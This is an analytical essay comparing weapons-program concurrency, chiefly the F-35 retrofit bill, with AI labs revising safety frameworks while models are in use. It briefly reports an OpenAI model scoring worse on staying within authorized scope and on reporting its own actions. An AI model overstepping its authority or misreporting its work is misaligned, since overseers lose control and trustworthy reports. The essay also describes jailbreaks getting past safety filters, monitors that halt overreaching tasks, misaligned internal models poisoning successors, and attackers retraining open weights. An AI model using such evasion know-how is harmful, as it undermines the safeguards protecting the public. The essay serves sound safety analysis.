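# The costs of writing AI safety standards while frontier models are already in use

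## What it means to write safety requirements during deployment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since September 2023, a growing number of them have published safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. The public had already been using ChatGPT for most of a year when the first framework appeared. The companies have kept rewriting their frameworks while training and selling newer models.

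This arrangement is familiar in weapons programs, where US government auditors call it concurrency. Managers start producing a weapon, and sometimes hand it to the troops, before engineers have finished designing and testing it. The auditors have followed such programs for decades and quantified the results. Nobody has kept similar records for AI developers, so the weapons record is a useful guide to which costs to look for, though it can't show how large they are for AI.

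### Concurrency in weapons programs

*Missile Defense* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, defines concurrency broadly. A program is concurrent if product development begins before technology development ends, or if production begins before product development ends. Technology development means finding out whether an idea works at all, and product development means turning it into a particular design. GAO considers a program highly concurrent if product development begins before the technologies are mature or the engineers have done the groundwork, or if production begins before independent testers have done much to confirm that the product works.

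A simplified timeline shows the difference. Each row is one stretch of time.

| Period | Sequential program | Concurrent program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Requirements, early design |
| 2 | Design | Requirements, design, first production |
| 3 | Test | Design, test, production, first use |
| 4 | Production | Test, production, use, changes to delivered units |
| 5 | Use | Use, changes to delivered units |

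If a test in period 3 reveals a fault, the sequential program only has to change a drawing, while the concurrent program must also change the production line and every unit it has already delivered. The attraction of concurrency is that the program has had something in service since period 3. According to GAO, programs usually choose concurrency to get a system into service sooner, meet an urgent need, avoid fielding obsolete technology or keep a skilled workforce busy.

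Missile defense shows both the benefit and the drawback of deploying a system before it is proven. In 2002 the President directed the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that develops defenses against ballistic missiles, to field a first set of them by 2004. The agency delivered the first interceptor of its ground-based system on time. But that type of interceptor, the system's central component, did not complete an intercept in a test until 2006, when the defense had already been in place for two years. The agency later had to start an extensive program to retrofit these interceptors.

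GAO accepts some overlap. It allows for ordering parts with long delivery times before the formal decision to produce, provided that developers have substantially finished their own testing and confirmed that the design works.

GAO's auditors can say what concurrency cost because a major weapons program normally has a baseline, an official statement made early in development of what the system will cost, when it will arrive and what it will be able to do. The auditors compare that baseline with what happened. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's costliest programs, and the department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive systems. A table in GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* puts that aircraft's acquisition costs $89.5 billion above its 2012 baseline estimate.

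A baseline is only a measure, though, and a program can stick to a bad one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) faults the Defense Department for locking in cost, schedule and performance from the start. It points instead to leading commercial companies, which reassess the case for each product at least every six months, let requirements evolve, and run cycles of design, validation and production that often overlap. Despite the overlap, this is consistent with GAO's 2012 position, because these companies hold back their largest investments until they have validated a design, and they stop designing a version's hardware before they prepare its parts for production. Both reports warn against making large commitments before a program has the knowledge to support them, and overlap is dangerous to the extent that it leads to such commitments.

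### How a frontier model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six phases that an AI model passes through.

Developers first collect and clean data. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model by showing it examples of good work in a field and rewarding it for desirable outputs, typically alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Next, in system integration, they build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. At this stage developers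 can also add a filter that blocks harmful requests. After deploying the system, they monitor and update it, often through further training.

According to the same report, these steps "often overlap in an iterative manner". A developer may be retraining one version of a model while customers use another. How much the developer can change a model after release depends on how it was released. A company that serves a model from its own computers can alter or withdraw it, but cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

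Deployment also starts before a model's public launch, because developers use their models inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for defining internal deployment by the kind of work a model does. Their definition covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks": AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining training infrastructure. It includes models that outsiders can also use, since these may be doing sensitive work inside the company too.

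Development and use can overlap extensively. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic said its staff had "widely used" its Mythos model in the later stages of development, before release. If a model used this way is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or if an attacker has compromised it, it could corrupt safety research or poison its successor's training data. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent this, so "fielding" here includes internal use.

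### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. These differ a good deal, but most follow the same chain of reasoning.

The company first describes a threat, a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company then derives a capability threshold from the threat. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have provided. Evaluations then show whether a model has reached the threshold. Evaluators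 may try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by training away its refusals, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

The safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold fall into two groups: security to prevent theft of the model's weights, and limits on what users can get the model to do. Their timing depends on the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. A framework also names the people responsible. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI an internal advisory group approves the threat descriptions.

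By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include protections at deployment, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the framework itself. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve companies therefore planned for revision from the beginning, including the four that set no conditions for halting.

### Releases and requirements in order

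The main dates show how the requirements trailed the products.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks; four more join later |
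| August 2025 | The EU's first legal duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier AI |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Before September 2023, developers tested and filtered their models but had no published rule that tied a given test result to a given protection. The first such rule came nearly ten months after ChatGPT's release, and no law required anything similar until more than two and a half years after the release. Developers continued to release new models throughout this period.

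### Unwritten, untested and unmet requirements

"Writing the rules during deployment" can describe three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a system goes into use before the requirement exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, describes several capability thresholds but says the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed them, or which protections will then be necessary. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic values this flexibility but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. In the nearest weapons case, which came at an earlier phase, GAO urged the Missile Defense Agency in 2012 not to commit to developing a new interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIB, until it had defined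 the requirements and shown that they were feasible. The Pentagon cancelled the program the next year.

In other cases a written requirement exists, but nobody knows whether the system meets it. This was true of the 2004 ground-based interceptors until 2006, and partly true of Anthropic's models in 2024. The company's first framework required evaluations to give warning well before a model reached a threshold, with a safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence anyway. Some evaluations had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal and may well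 be right, but it was relying on judgement where the policy had called for measurement.

The third situation is a known shortfall, in which a check has shown that the system or its maker does not meet an existing requirement. The Missile Defense Agency delivered twelve interceptors of an improved type although both attempts to test it had failed, and after the second failure it had to retrofit the ten it had not used up in tests. In a far milder case, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. Instead of having to fix the shortfall, as the agency did, Anthropic extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed evaluations are worse. That argument is reasonable, but the company could have extended the deadline even if it had not been.

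One requirement can pass through all of these states. For example, a developer releases a model, writes a rule for it some months later, takes even longer to develop a test, and then learns that the model fails.

Writing safety requirements during deployment can lead to four kinds of cost. A retrofit is the work of changing a system already built or in use so that it meets a requirement it did not meet when built. Late evidence is a test result that arrives after the decision it should have informed. Requirements churn is repeated change in what a system must satisfy, which can make earlier design and testing worthless. Lock-in occurs when reversing an early choice is so expensive that the choice persists even though people now know of a better one.

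### Who sets the requirements

The largest difference between the two cases is that a weapons program has a buyer. The Defense Department decides what a weapon must do, a contractor builds it, and GAO reports to Congress on the result. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an end to the department's central system for developing requirements and told the military services to review their own, but the requirements will still come from the buyer.

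AI developers largely set their own safety requirements. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". Even SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which leaves much of the content to the company.

A buyer can also be in a hurry, as the Missile Defense Agency was with another interceptor, the SM-3 Block IB. GAO had recommended that the agency complete three flight tests before committing to more production than those tests needed. In its follow-up to *Missile Defense* (2012), GAO records that the agency obtained permission in March 2013 to award a contract for the next batch's components before the third test, to avoid disrupting the production line. But the requirement, the test schedule and the decision to go ahead were all on record, and an auditor outside the program could compare them. Outsiders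 can also follow changes to Anthropic's policy, because the company publishes a dated changelog that lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, but no customer had to agree to those changes.

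## How retrofit costs arise, and what the F-35 shows

Retrofits are the easiest of the four costs to put a number on, because most of the bill comes from one multiplication. For any possible defect, the expected cost is the chance that the defect exists, times the number of units in the field when someone finds it, times the cost of fixing one unit. Two more items belong in the sum. Engineers have to design and test the fix once, however many units need it, and the owner has to do without each unit while mechanics work on it. Altogether:

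expected cost = p × (E + N × (c + d))

Here p is the chance that the defect exists, E is the one-time engineering cost, N is the number of units fielded, c is the cost of fixing one unit, and d is the cost of idling one unit during the work.

### One defect found at three different times

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model of military truck has a 50 percent chance of having a weak axle mount. Designing a stronger mount would cost $20 million. Fitting it to each finished truck would cost $2 million, and doing without that truck for two months would cost another $1 million.

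| Trucks fielded when testers find the defect | Engineering | Fixing trucks | Idle trucks | Total if the defect exists | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 100 | $20 million | $200 million | $100 million | $320 million | $160 million |
| 500 | $20 million | $1,000 million | $500 million | $1,520 million | $760 million |

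The expected cost is thirty times higher in the last row than in the first, although the defect and the repair are the same in every row. A program that tested before building any trucks would still pay for the engineering, so only the columns for fixing trucks and for idle trucks show costs of concurrency.

In practice, N is larger than the number of units in the field when the flaw is discovered, because the factory keeps building flawed units until the fix reaches the production line. If the factory delivers ten trucks a month and needs a year to introduce the new mount, the number of trucks in the middle row rises from 100 to 220, and the expected cost rises from $160 million to $340 million.

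The owner can also decline to pay. If fixing an old truck costs more than the truck is worth, it makes sense to leave it as it is or scrap it. The retrofit bill is then zero, although the owner has still lost part of what they paid for. This matters for the F-35, whose official retrofit bill is fairly modest.

### Why the Pentagon bought F-35s early

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps's F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. Development began in October 2001, and the Pentagon bought the first two production aircraft in 2007, before flight testing had completed any of its planned objectives.

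The aviation publication FlightGlobal explained the reasoning in December 2011. The F-35 was the first combat aircraft to start development after a revolution in digital design and simulation, so Pentagon planners expected testing to reveal fewer structural problems than usual. If the design was sound, it made sense to move Lockheed's workers from assembling test aircraft to production aircraft without a wasteful pause, and then to raise output steeply every year so that the workforce learned quickly.

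In the formula's terms, the planners assumed a low p. A panel of five acquisition experts reviewed that assumption for the Pentagon in late 2011. Their review, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?*, found that the department had accepted the risk because it expected "the need for rework of early procured aircraft would be modest". But testers were still finding problems at a rate more typical of the early design stage of previous aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the panel found no fault serious enough to stop production. It recommended holding US orders at 30 aircraft a year until Lockheed had shown that the design was mature.

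GAO had never accepted the planners' theory. In 2007 it urged the Pentagon to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year for three years, until each version had demonstrated its basic flying qualities. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2009) records that the Pentagon instead wanted to buy 169 aircraft sooner than planned, although two new estimates showed development taking one to three years longer than the Pentagon had told Congress and costing $2.4 billion to $7.4 billion more.

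In March 2013, GAO compared US F-35 purchases with the share of flight testing completed in time to inform each year's order. It measured testing in test points, which are specific, measurable objectives for a flight.

| Fiscal year | US aircraft bought to date | Spending to date | Test points completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 | $7.1 billion | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | $14.3 billion | 2% |
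| 2011 | 90 | $21.3 billion | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6 billion | 22% |
| 2014 (plan) | 179 | $40.1 billion | 54% |
| 2016 (plan) | 289 | $57.8 billion | 91% |
| 2017 (plan) | 365 | $69.0 billion | 100% |

These numbers already reflect a slowdown by the Pentagon. Its restructured plans had pushed 410 aircraft beyond 2017, and without that change N would have been far larger for every defect testers had yet to find.

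### What testing found

In November 2010 a bulkhead, one of the frames that carry the main loads in the fuselage, failed on an F-35B after 1,500 hours of a ground test that simulates years of flying. The planned life of the aircraft is 8,000 hours. Lockheed acknowledged a design error. Ten months later testers found a crack in a rib at the root of an F-35A's wing, and further reviews identified weak spots in all three versions of the aircraft. Each problem needed only a local repair, but officials had to plan changes to the test aircraft, the production aircraft already built and the production line.

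New defects kept turning up for years. The F-35C's original arresting hook, which catches a wire on the carrier's deck, was deficient and had to be redesigned. In 2016 the estimated cost of retrofits rose by $70 million, which GAO attributed partly to unforeseen problems with the F-35C's outer wing and the F-35B's landing gear.

Software defects had a different effect, because fixing them delayed later versions. Early in 2016, the software running the F-35's sensors and weapons kept shutting down and restarting without warning. Managers took people off the next version, called Block 3F, to fix the current one before the Air Force's deadline for declaring the aircraft ready for combat. Block 3F then had instability problems of its own, and its final planned version reached testers nearly ten months late. GAO found that the program had been diverting resources from the next version to fix the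 last one for years, and that the delays had compounded.

Installing new software on an aircraft is usually much cheaper than replacing a bulkhead, and program officials told GAO that they expected later retrofits to cost less for this reason. Bad software hurt the program mostly by causing delays. In April 2017 the program office expected to finish developmental testing, which checks the design, that October. It estimated that the delay would add $532 million to development costs. Based on how fast the program had been completing test points, GAO projected that testing would end in May 2018 and that the delay would add more than $1.7 billion. Testing ended in April 2018.

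Delay also increases N. GAO calculated that if operational testing, which puts the aircraft through realistic combat conditions, slipped to 2020, the program would have bought 584 aircraft by the end of testing instead of 498. Any problem the testers found could then affect another 86 aircraft. Testing took even longer than that because the program was late in completing a simulator it needed for the final tests. By May 2023, according to GAO, the Pentagon was acquiring more than 125 aircraft a year, "essentially at full production rates", without having formally approved full-rate production.

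The Defense Department approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, though the original plan had set that approval for 2012. By March 2024, GAO reported, the program had delivered more than 990 aircraft to the US services and foreign buyers.

### How the Pentagon counted the cost

Before the Pentagon published any figures, estimates of the F-35 retrofit bill could differ by a factor of twelve, entirely because of disagreement over how many aircraft needed the changes (N) and the cost per aircraft (c). A Senate report suggested that the F-35 might cost as much to fix as an earlier fighter, the F-22, at $10 million per aircraft. Lockheed said that the F-22 figure was about $5 million. It also believed that only 88 F-35s would need the full set of changes, because the hardware would not change after the fifth annual production lot. FlightGlobal calculated a total of $440 million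 for 88 aircraft at $5 million each, and $5.4 billion for all 543 aircraft due by 2017 at $10 million each.

Congress then required regular reports, in which the Pentagon defines concurrency costs as the cost of changing early production aircraft because of deficiencies found in ground tests, flight tests or new engineering analysis. It counts recurring engineering work, introducing each change on the production line and retrofitting finished aircraft. Retrofits make up most of the total. The Pentagon adds up the costs of known problems, plus an allowance for problems it expects testing to reveal.

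James Drew, a reporter who obtained the March 2015 report, listed several earlier estimates beside the new one. Breaking Defense published the 2014 figure. The later figures come from Inside Defense and from Aviation Week's *Pentagon Estimates F-35 Concurrency Costs Total $1.41B*.

| Date of estimate | Concurrency cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | $2.57 billion | Drew |
| May 2013 | $1.75 billion | Drew |
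| Early 2014 | $1.65 billion | Breaking Defense |
| March 2015 | $1.69 billion | Drew |
| 2016 | $1.76 billion | Inside Defense |
| March 2017 | $1.44 billion | Inside Defense |
| March 2018 | $1.41 billion | Aviation Week |

According to GAO's 2013 audit, the F-35 program office expected to spend about $900 million retrofitting aircraft from the first four lots, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 US aircraft in them. It projected another $827 million for the next six lots, bringing the total to about $1.7 billion for 289 aircraft, an average of $6 million each. The 231 later aircraft averaged only $3.6 million because they were built with many of the fixes already in place.

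The biggest fall in the series, about $800 million between September 2012 and May 2013, occurred because the Pentagon adopted a new cost model, Inside Defense reported. Part of the 2017 reduction also came from an accounting change. According to a program spokeswoman quoted by Inside Defense, the program office had removed the cost of taking apart test airframes to inspect them after a third simulated lifetime, and some problems it had forecast had not occurred. A year later, the office restored the cost of one of those inspections, about $40 million, because structural damage had forced it to cancel the F-35B's third round of testing.

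Winslow Wheeler, a critic of the program, objected in 2013 that nobody could know the true cost until operational testing was over. He was right in principle, but the estimates proved more reliable than he implied. Known problems accounted for $1.19 billion of the total in 2015 and $1.38 billion in 2018, while the allowance for undiscovered ones fell from $500 million to $30 million. Costs were shifting from the allowance to known problems, roughly as one would expect if the forecast was sound. The $30 million does look low, since the program still had 966 open deficiencies in January 2018, including 111 that could endanger safety, security or another critical requirement. GAO warned that delaying some of the repairs until after full-rate production could increase the cost.

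The definition excludes the one-time cost of engineering each solution and the cost of planned upgrades from one software version to the next, even when an early aircraft needs the upgrade to fight. The reports cover only American aircraft. They also take account of a clause in the contracts for lots five to eight that makes Lockheed pay half the cost of concurrency changes, so the total apparently excludes the company's share. Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker, agreed to pay most of the cost of correcting a fault that had temporarily grounded the fleet in 2014.

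The retrofit cost figures also leave out the time aircraft spend idle. In early 2017 the program had 23 aircraft that needed a total of 155 retrofits before operational testing could start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the program's plan for the repair depots allowed seven months to bring each test aircraft up to the Block 3F standard. At that rate, the 23 aircraft would together lose more than 13 years of use.

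### Early aircraft that were not worth upgrading

Retrofit costs leave out aircraft that are never upgraded. In October 2017 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that argues for testing weapons before buying them in quantity, drew attention to this gap. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the F-35 program, had said that his office was exploring whether to leave 108 early F-35As without upgrades, because upgrading them would compete with new aircraft for money. The software on these early aircraft limited their combat ability, and the Pentagon's testers had warned that pilots flying them would have to avoid enemy threats and rely on other aircraft for support.

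POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* (2017) put the purchase price of the 108 aircraft at $14.1 billion, using Lockheed and Air Force figures that cover little more than the aircraft themselves. With engines and support equipment, the price came to $21.4 billion. Adding the Marine Corps and Navy aircraft bought in the same years brought the total to $39.4 billion for 189 aircraft.

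These sums overstate the waste, because they are what the services paid for the aircraft, and an F-35 with early software can still train pilots. The loss is the difference between the value of what the services paid for and the value of what they got, which is much smaller and much harder to calculate. The program office also told POGO that it knew of no option under consideration to leave the aircraft permanently at the old standard, and that its own analysis favored upgrading them. It admitted having given the services data on that possibility, which Grazier (2017), in *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*, took as evidence that it had considered abandoning the upgrades.

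POGO was nonetheless right about the incentive. The program office had estimated that bringing the earliest F-35As to a useful combat standard would cost $6 million each, according to Inside Defense, and that figure left out some expenses. *Air Force Could Ditch Oldest F-35 Jets as Part of Fighter Downsizing* (2021) quotes an Air Force general, S. Clinton Hinote, who said that the service would have to consider retiring its oldest F-35s, which it used for training. "Retrofit cost is a key consideration," he said. The Air Force later decided to phase out older F-35s instead of bringing them to the newest standard, Block 4, according to Everstine's *U.S. Air Force To Replace, Instead Of Upgrade, Older F-35As*. The decision shows that an aircraft can have a shorter useful career because it was built early, but not that the older F-35s failed to meet their first requirements, since Block 4 goes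 beyond what the Pentagon originally ordered.

Some early F-35Bs may wear out well before their planned 8,000 flight hours. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the program stopped the F-35B's durability test in February 2017 because the test airframe had needed so many repairs that it no longer represented the production aircraft. DOT&E later warned that the oldest F-35Bs might last only 2,100 hours, about a quarter of the plan. The Marine Corps might have to start grounding or retiring them as early as 2026, according to The War Zone's *USMC's Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter*. The program ordered a new test airframe, but it has the redesigned structure that DOT&E associates with lot nine and later, so testing it would reveal little about the aircraft most at risk.

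### Did early production pay for itself?

Supporters of the program can point to a steep fall in the average unit price, which Lockheed Martin puts at 65 percent since 2011. Winter (2019) told Congress that contract awards had brought the F-35A down to about $89 million. Workers learned to build the aircraft faster. The first production F-35A, delivered in May 2011, took about 149,000 hours of labor at Lockheed's plant, and one delivered in December 2012 took about 94,000. Lockheed argued in 2011 that freezing production would lose this efficiency and force the services to fly their old fighters for longer.

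The retrofit bill was also small compared with what the aircraft cost. The 2013 estimate was 3 percent of the $57.8 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on the first 289 aircraft. For the first four lots alone, the figure was about 6 percent. The 2018 estimate of $1.4 billion was only about a third of one percent of the program's expected acquisition cost of $406 billion, but most of that $406 billion was for aircraft that the Pentagon had not yet bought. These percentages are tolerable, and if retrofits were the full cost of concurrency, early production might well have been a reasonable gamble.

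The omitted costs are harder to dismiss, though only some of them have a price.

| Cost outside the concurrency reports | Size | Connection to concurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Overruns on the first four production contracts | $1.2 billion, of which the government's share was about $756 million | GAO attributed the poor cost performance largely to concurrency |
| Extending the life of old fighters and buying more of them | About $8 billion | Due to F-35 delays, which had several causes |
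| Extra development work after late software | $532 million to more than $1.7 billion, as estimated in 2017 | Partly due to repairing one version while developing the next |
| Aircraft idle during retrofits | No published total | Direct |
| Early aircraft with less ability or a shorter life | No agreed figure; POGO's purchase prices are far above the likely loss | Direct, except where the missing upgrade is a new requirement |

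Attributing the government's share of the overruns and the whole $8 billion to concurrency would raise its cost from 3 percent of early spending to about 18 percent. That is certainly too high, because a program that tested first would also have needed to keep old fighters flying, perhaps for longer. But 3 percent is too low, and where the true figure falls between them depends mostly on how much of the delay concurrency caused.

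The fall in price is weaker evidence than it seems. Workers get faster as they build more aircraft, whenever they start, so a later start might only have postponed the savings. It might even have increased them, because a workforce that began with a stable design would have had fewer interruptions. GAO found that design changes were among the causes of late deliveries, and in 2013 the forecast was for around 200 a month until 2019. The 65 percent fall is also measured from the very expensive aircraft of 2011. The Pentagon's estimate of the average procurement cost over the whole program rose from $69 million per aircraft in 2001 to $137 million in 2012 and about $141 million in 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

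The aircraft were also late despite the overlap. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in 2015 and the Air Force followed in 2016, both with limited abilities and five to six years later than originally planned. GAO considers concurrency and inadequate knowledge at the start to be the major drivers of the program's cost growth and delays. It has not separated their effects, which is hard to do because the Pentagon would have lost much less by overestimating the design if it had bought fewer aircraft before testing it.

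## Adding safeguards to AI models already trained or in use

Mechanics have to strengthen F-35s one at a time, but when OpenAI or Anthropic changes a model that runs on its own servers, every customer gets the change at once because they all send their requests to the same system. N in the retrofit formula therefore falls from hundreds of units to roughly one. The cost of idle units also nearly disappears, since the company can prepare the new version while the old one keeps running.

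N is slightly more than one, because a developer sells several models through several products. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, along with a monitor that halts tasks in which the model may be exceeding its authority. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor may ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software is calling Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI has to design and test both versions, which is still far fewer than hundreds.

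The formula also leaves out a cost that matters much more for AI models than for aircraft. A stronger bulkhead needs little further spending once it is in place, while many AI safeguards use computing power on every request for as long as the model is in service. For a model on the developer's own servers, a better sum is:

cost = E + s × C × T + B

E is again the one-time engineering cost. The compute overhead, s, is the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a share of the computation it protects or monitors. C is the company's monthly spending on that computation, T is the number of months the safeguard runs, and B is the value of the legitimate work it blocks or delays. If a company spends $100 million a month running a model (an invented figure), a filter with a 20 percent overhead costs $240 million a year, and one with a 1 percent overhead costs $12 million. This cost rises as the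 model is used more, even though there is still only one model to fix.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded, however much it spends. It can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one need not switch, and anyone planning to misuse it has a good reason not to. They can run their copy without a filter, or train it further until it stops refusing.

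### Five kinds of retrofit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups safeguards by how they work. Some limit what a model can do, while others shape its behavior, detect and interrupt harmful use, or control who has access. For a model that already exists, it also matters how much finished work the developer has to redo or give up.

| Retrofit | What changes | Main cost | What it cannot fix |
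|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or monitor | Software around the model | Computation on every request, wrongful refusals | What the model knows, and how it behaves if someone gets past the filter |
| Further training | The model's weights | A training run and a new round of safety tests | Knowledge that stays in the weights |
| Retraining from the start | Everything the model has learned | Most of the original training bill, and months of delay | Dangerous information that a user supplies or the model looks up |
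| Restricting access | Who may use which abilities | Lost sales and lost legitimate work | Misuse by approved users, and the model's behavior inside the company |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone outside can use the model | The model's whole value to its customers | Harm already done, and copies outside the developer's control |

The table runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but the order doesn't hold in every case. For example, a company can restrict a rarely used ability in a day for much less than retraining would cost. Restrictions are near the bottom of the table because customers bear part of the cost until the company lifts them.

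### What a filter costs

Anthropic has published the best measurements of the cheapest retrofit, which is to filter a model's requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two filters, each a language model trained to recognize harmful content. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

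To train the filters, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. To cover a new danger, developers can therefore revise the list and retrain the filters without changing the main model. The team did this for chemical weapons. In automated tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the model refused more than 95 percent with the filters and 14 percent without them.

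The filters added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, and refusals on Anthropic's Claude.ai service rose by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers had built an earlier prototype for robustness, and as a result it refused requests far more often. It held up well against 405 invited testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it.

Sharma and colleagues considered the system's overhead and refusal rate compatible with commercial use. A year later, a team that included several of the same people wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that both had limited the system's viability. They had also found new kinds of jailbreak that got past it.

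The first improvement replaced the separate filters with one that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which increased the computation needed for filtering by about half. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The team then reduced the computation in two steps. First, a small filter read every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger filter. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4. Next, the researchers added a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activity the main model has already produced. The final system needed less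 than a fortieth of the computation of the filter they had started with.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Compute overhead | 23.7% | About 1% (calculated below) |
| Effect on real traffic | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | Filter flags 0.05% of exchanges |
| The same, per million exchanges | 3,800 | 500 |

The 1 percent figure comes from combining the two papers. Increasing 23.7 percent by half gives about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent. The estimate is rough, because the papers used different versions of the filters and put them around different models. The refusal figures aren't fully comparable either, because Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on real traffic, without letting it block anything. Both refusal figures are upper limits on wrongful refusals, because some of the requests may have been harmful.

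If a company spent $100 million a month on protected computation, the 2025 filter would cost it about $284 million a year and the 2026 filter about $11 million. Waiting for the 2026 filter would have saved the company a lot of money but left it without the 2025 filter's protection for a year.

A filter leaves the main model's knowledge intact, so the protection depends on nobody getting past it. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all the target questions in full detail. But experts outside the paid testing program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find jailbreaks of that general kind for the version without probes. Anthropic can keep replacing its filters as people find such weaknesses, but each replacement means paying for new engineering and testing.

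### Protection built in early or added late

Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI used new training techniques to make Astra refuse harmful hacking requests. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The training may not explain the whole difference, because these are two different models. About one request in twelve still succeeded with Astra. OpenAI also put filters and monitoring around the model.

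The cost of further training includes a new round of safety tests, since training that improves one behavior can damage another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

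A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches in open-weight models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Then, as an attacker might, they trained the models on such documents to put the knowledge back.

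The models that had never seen the documents withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). That was more than ten times what models with existing protections added later could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering the data increased the computation used in training by less than 1 percent.

Suppose that a training run costs $100 million, again an invented number. By that last figure, filtering the data beforehand costs less than $1 million. A developer that decides to filter after training has to pay for both the filtering and a second run, so it spends more than a hundred times as much. It also loses the weeks or months that pretraining takes.

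That ratio may not hold for every safeguard. The experiment covered one field of knowledge and used a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A developer can only remove what it has already identified as dangerous, so the requirement has to exist before pretraining begins. Even then, the requirement would be hard to write in some fields. Much of what a model needs to know to attack software is also useful for repairing it, so removing that knowledge would make the model worse at a job customers want done.

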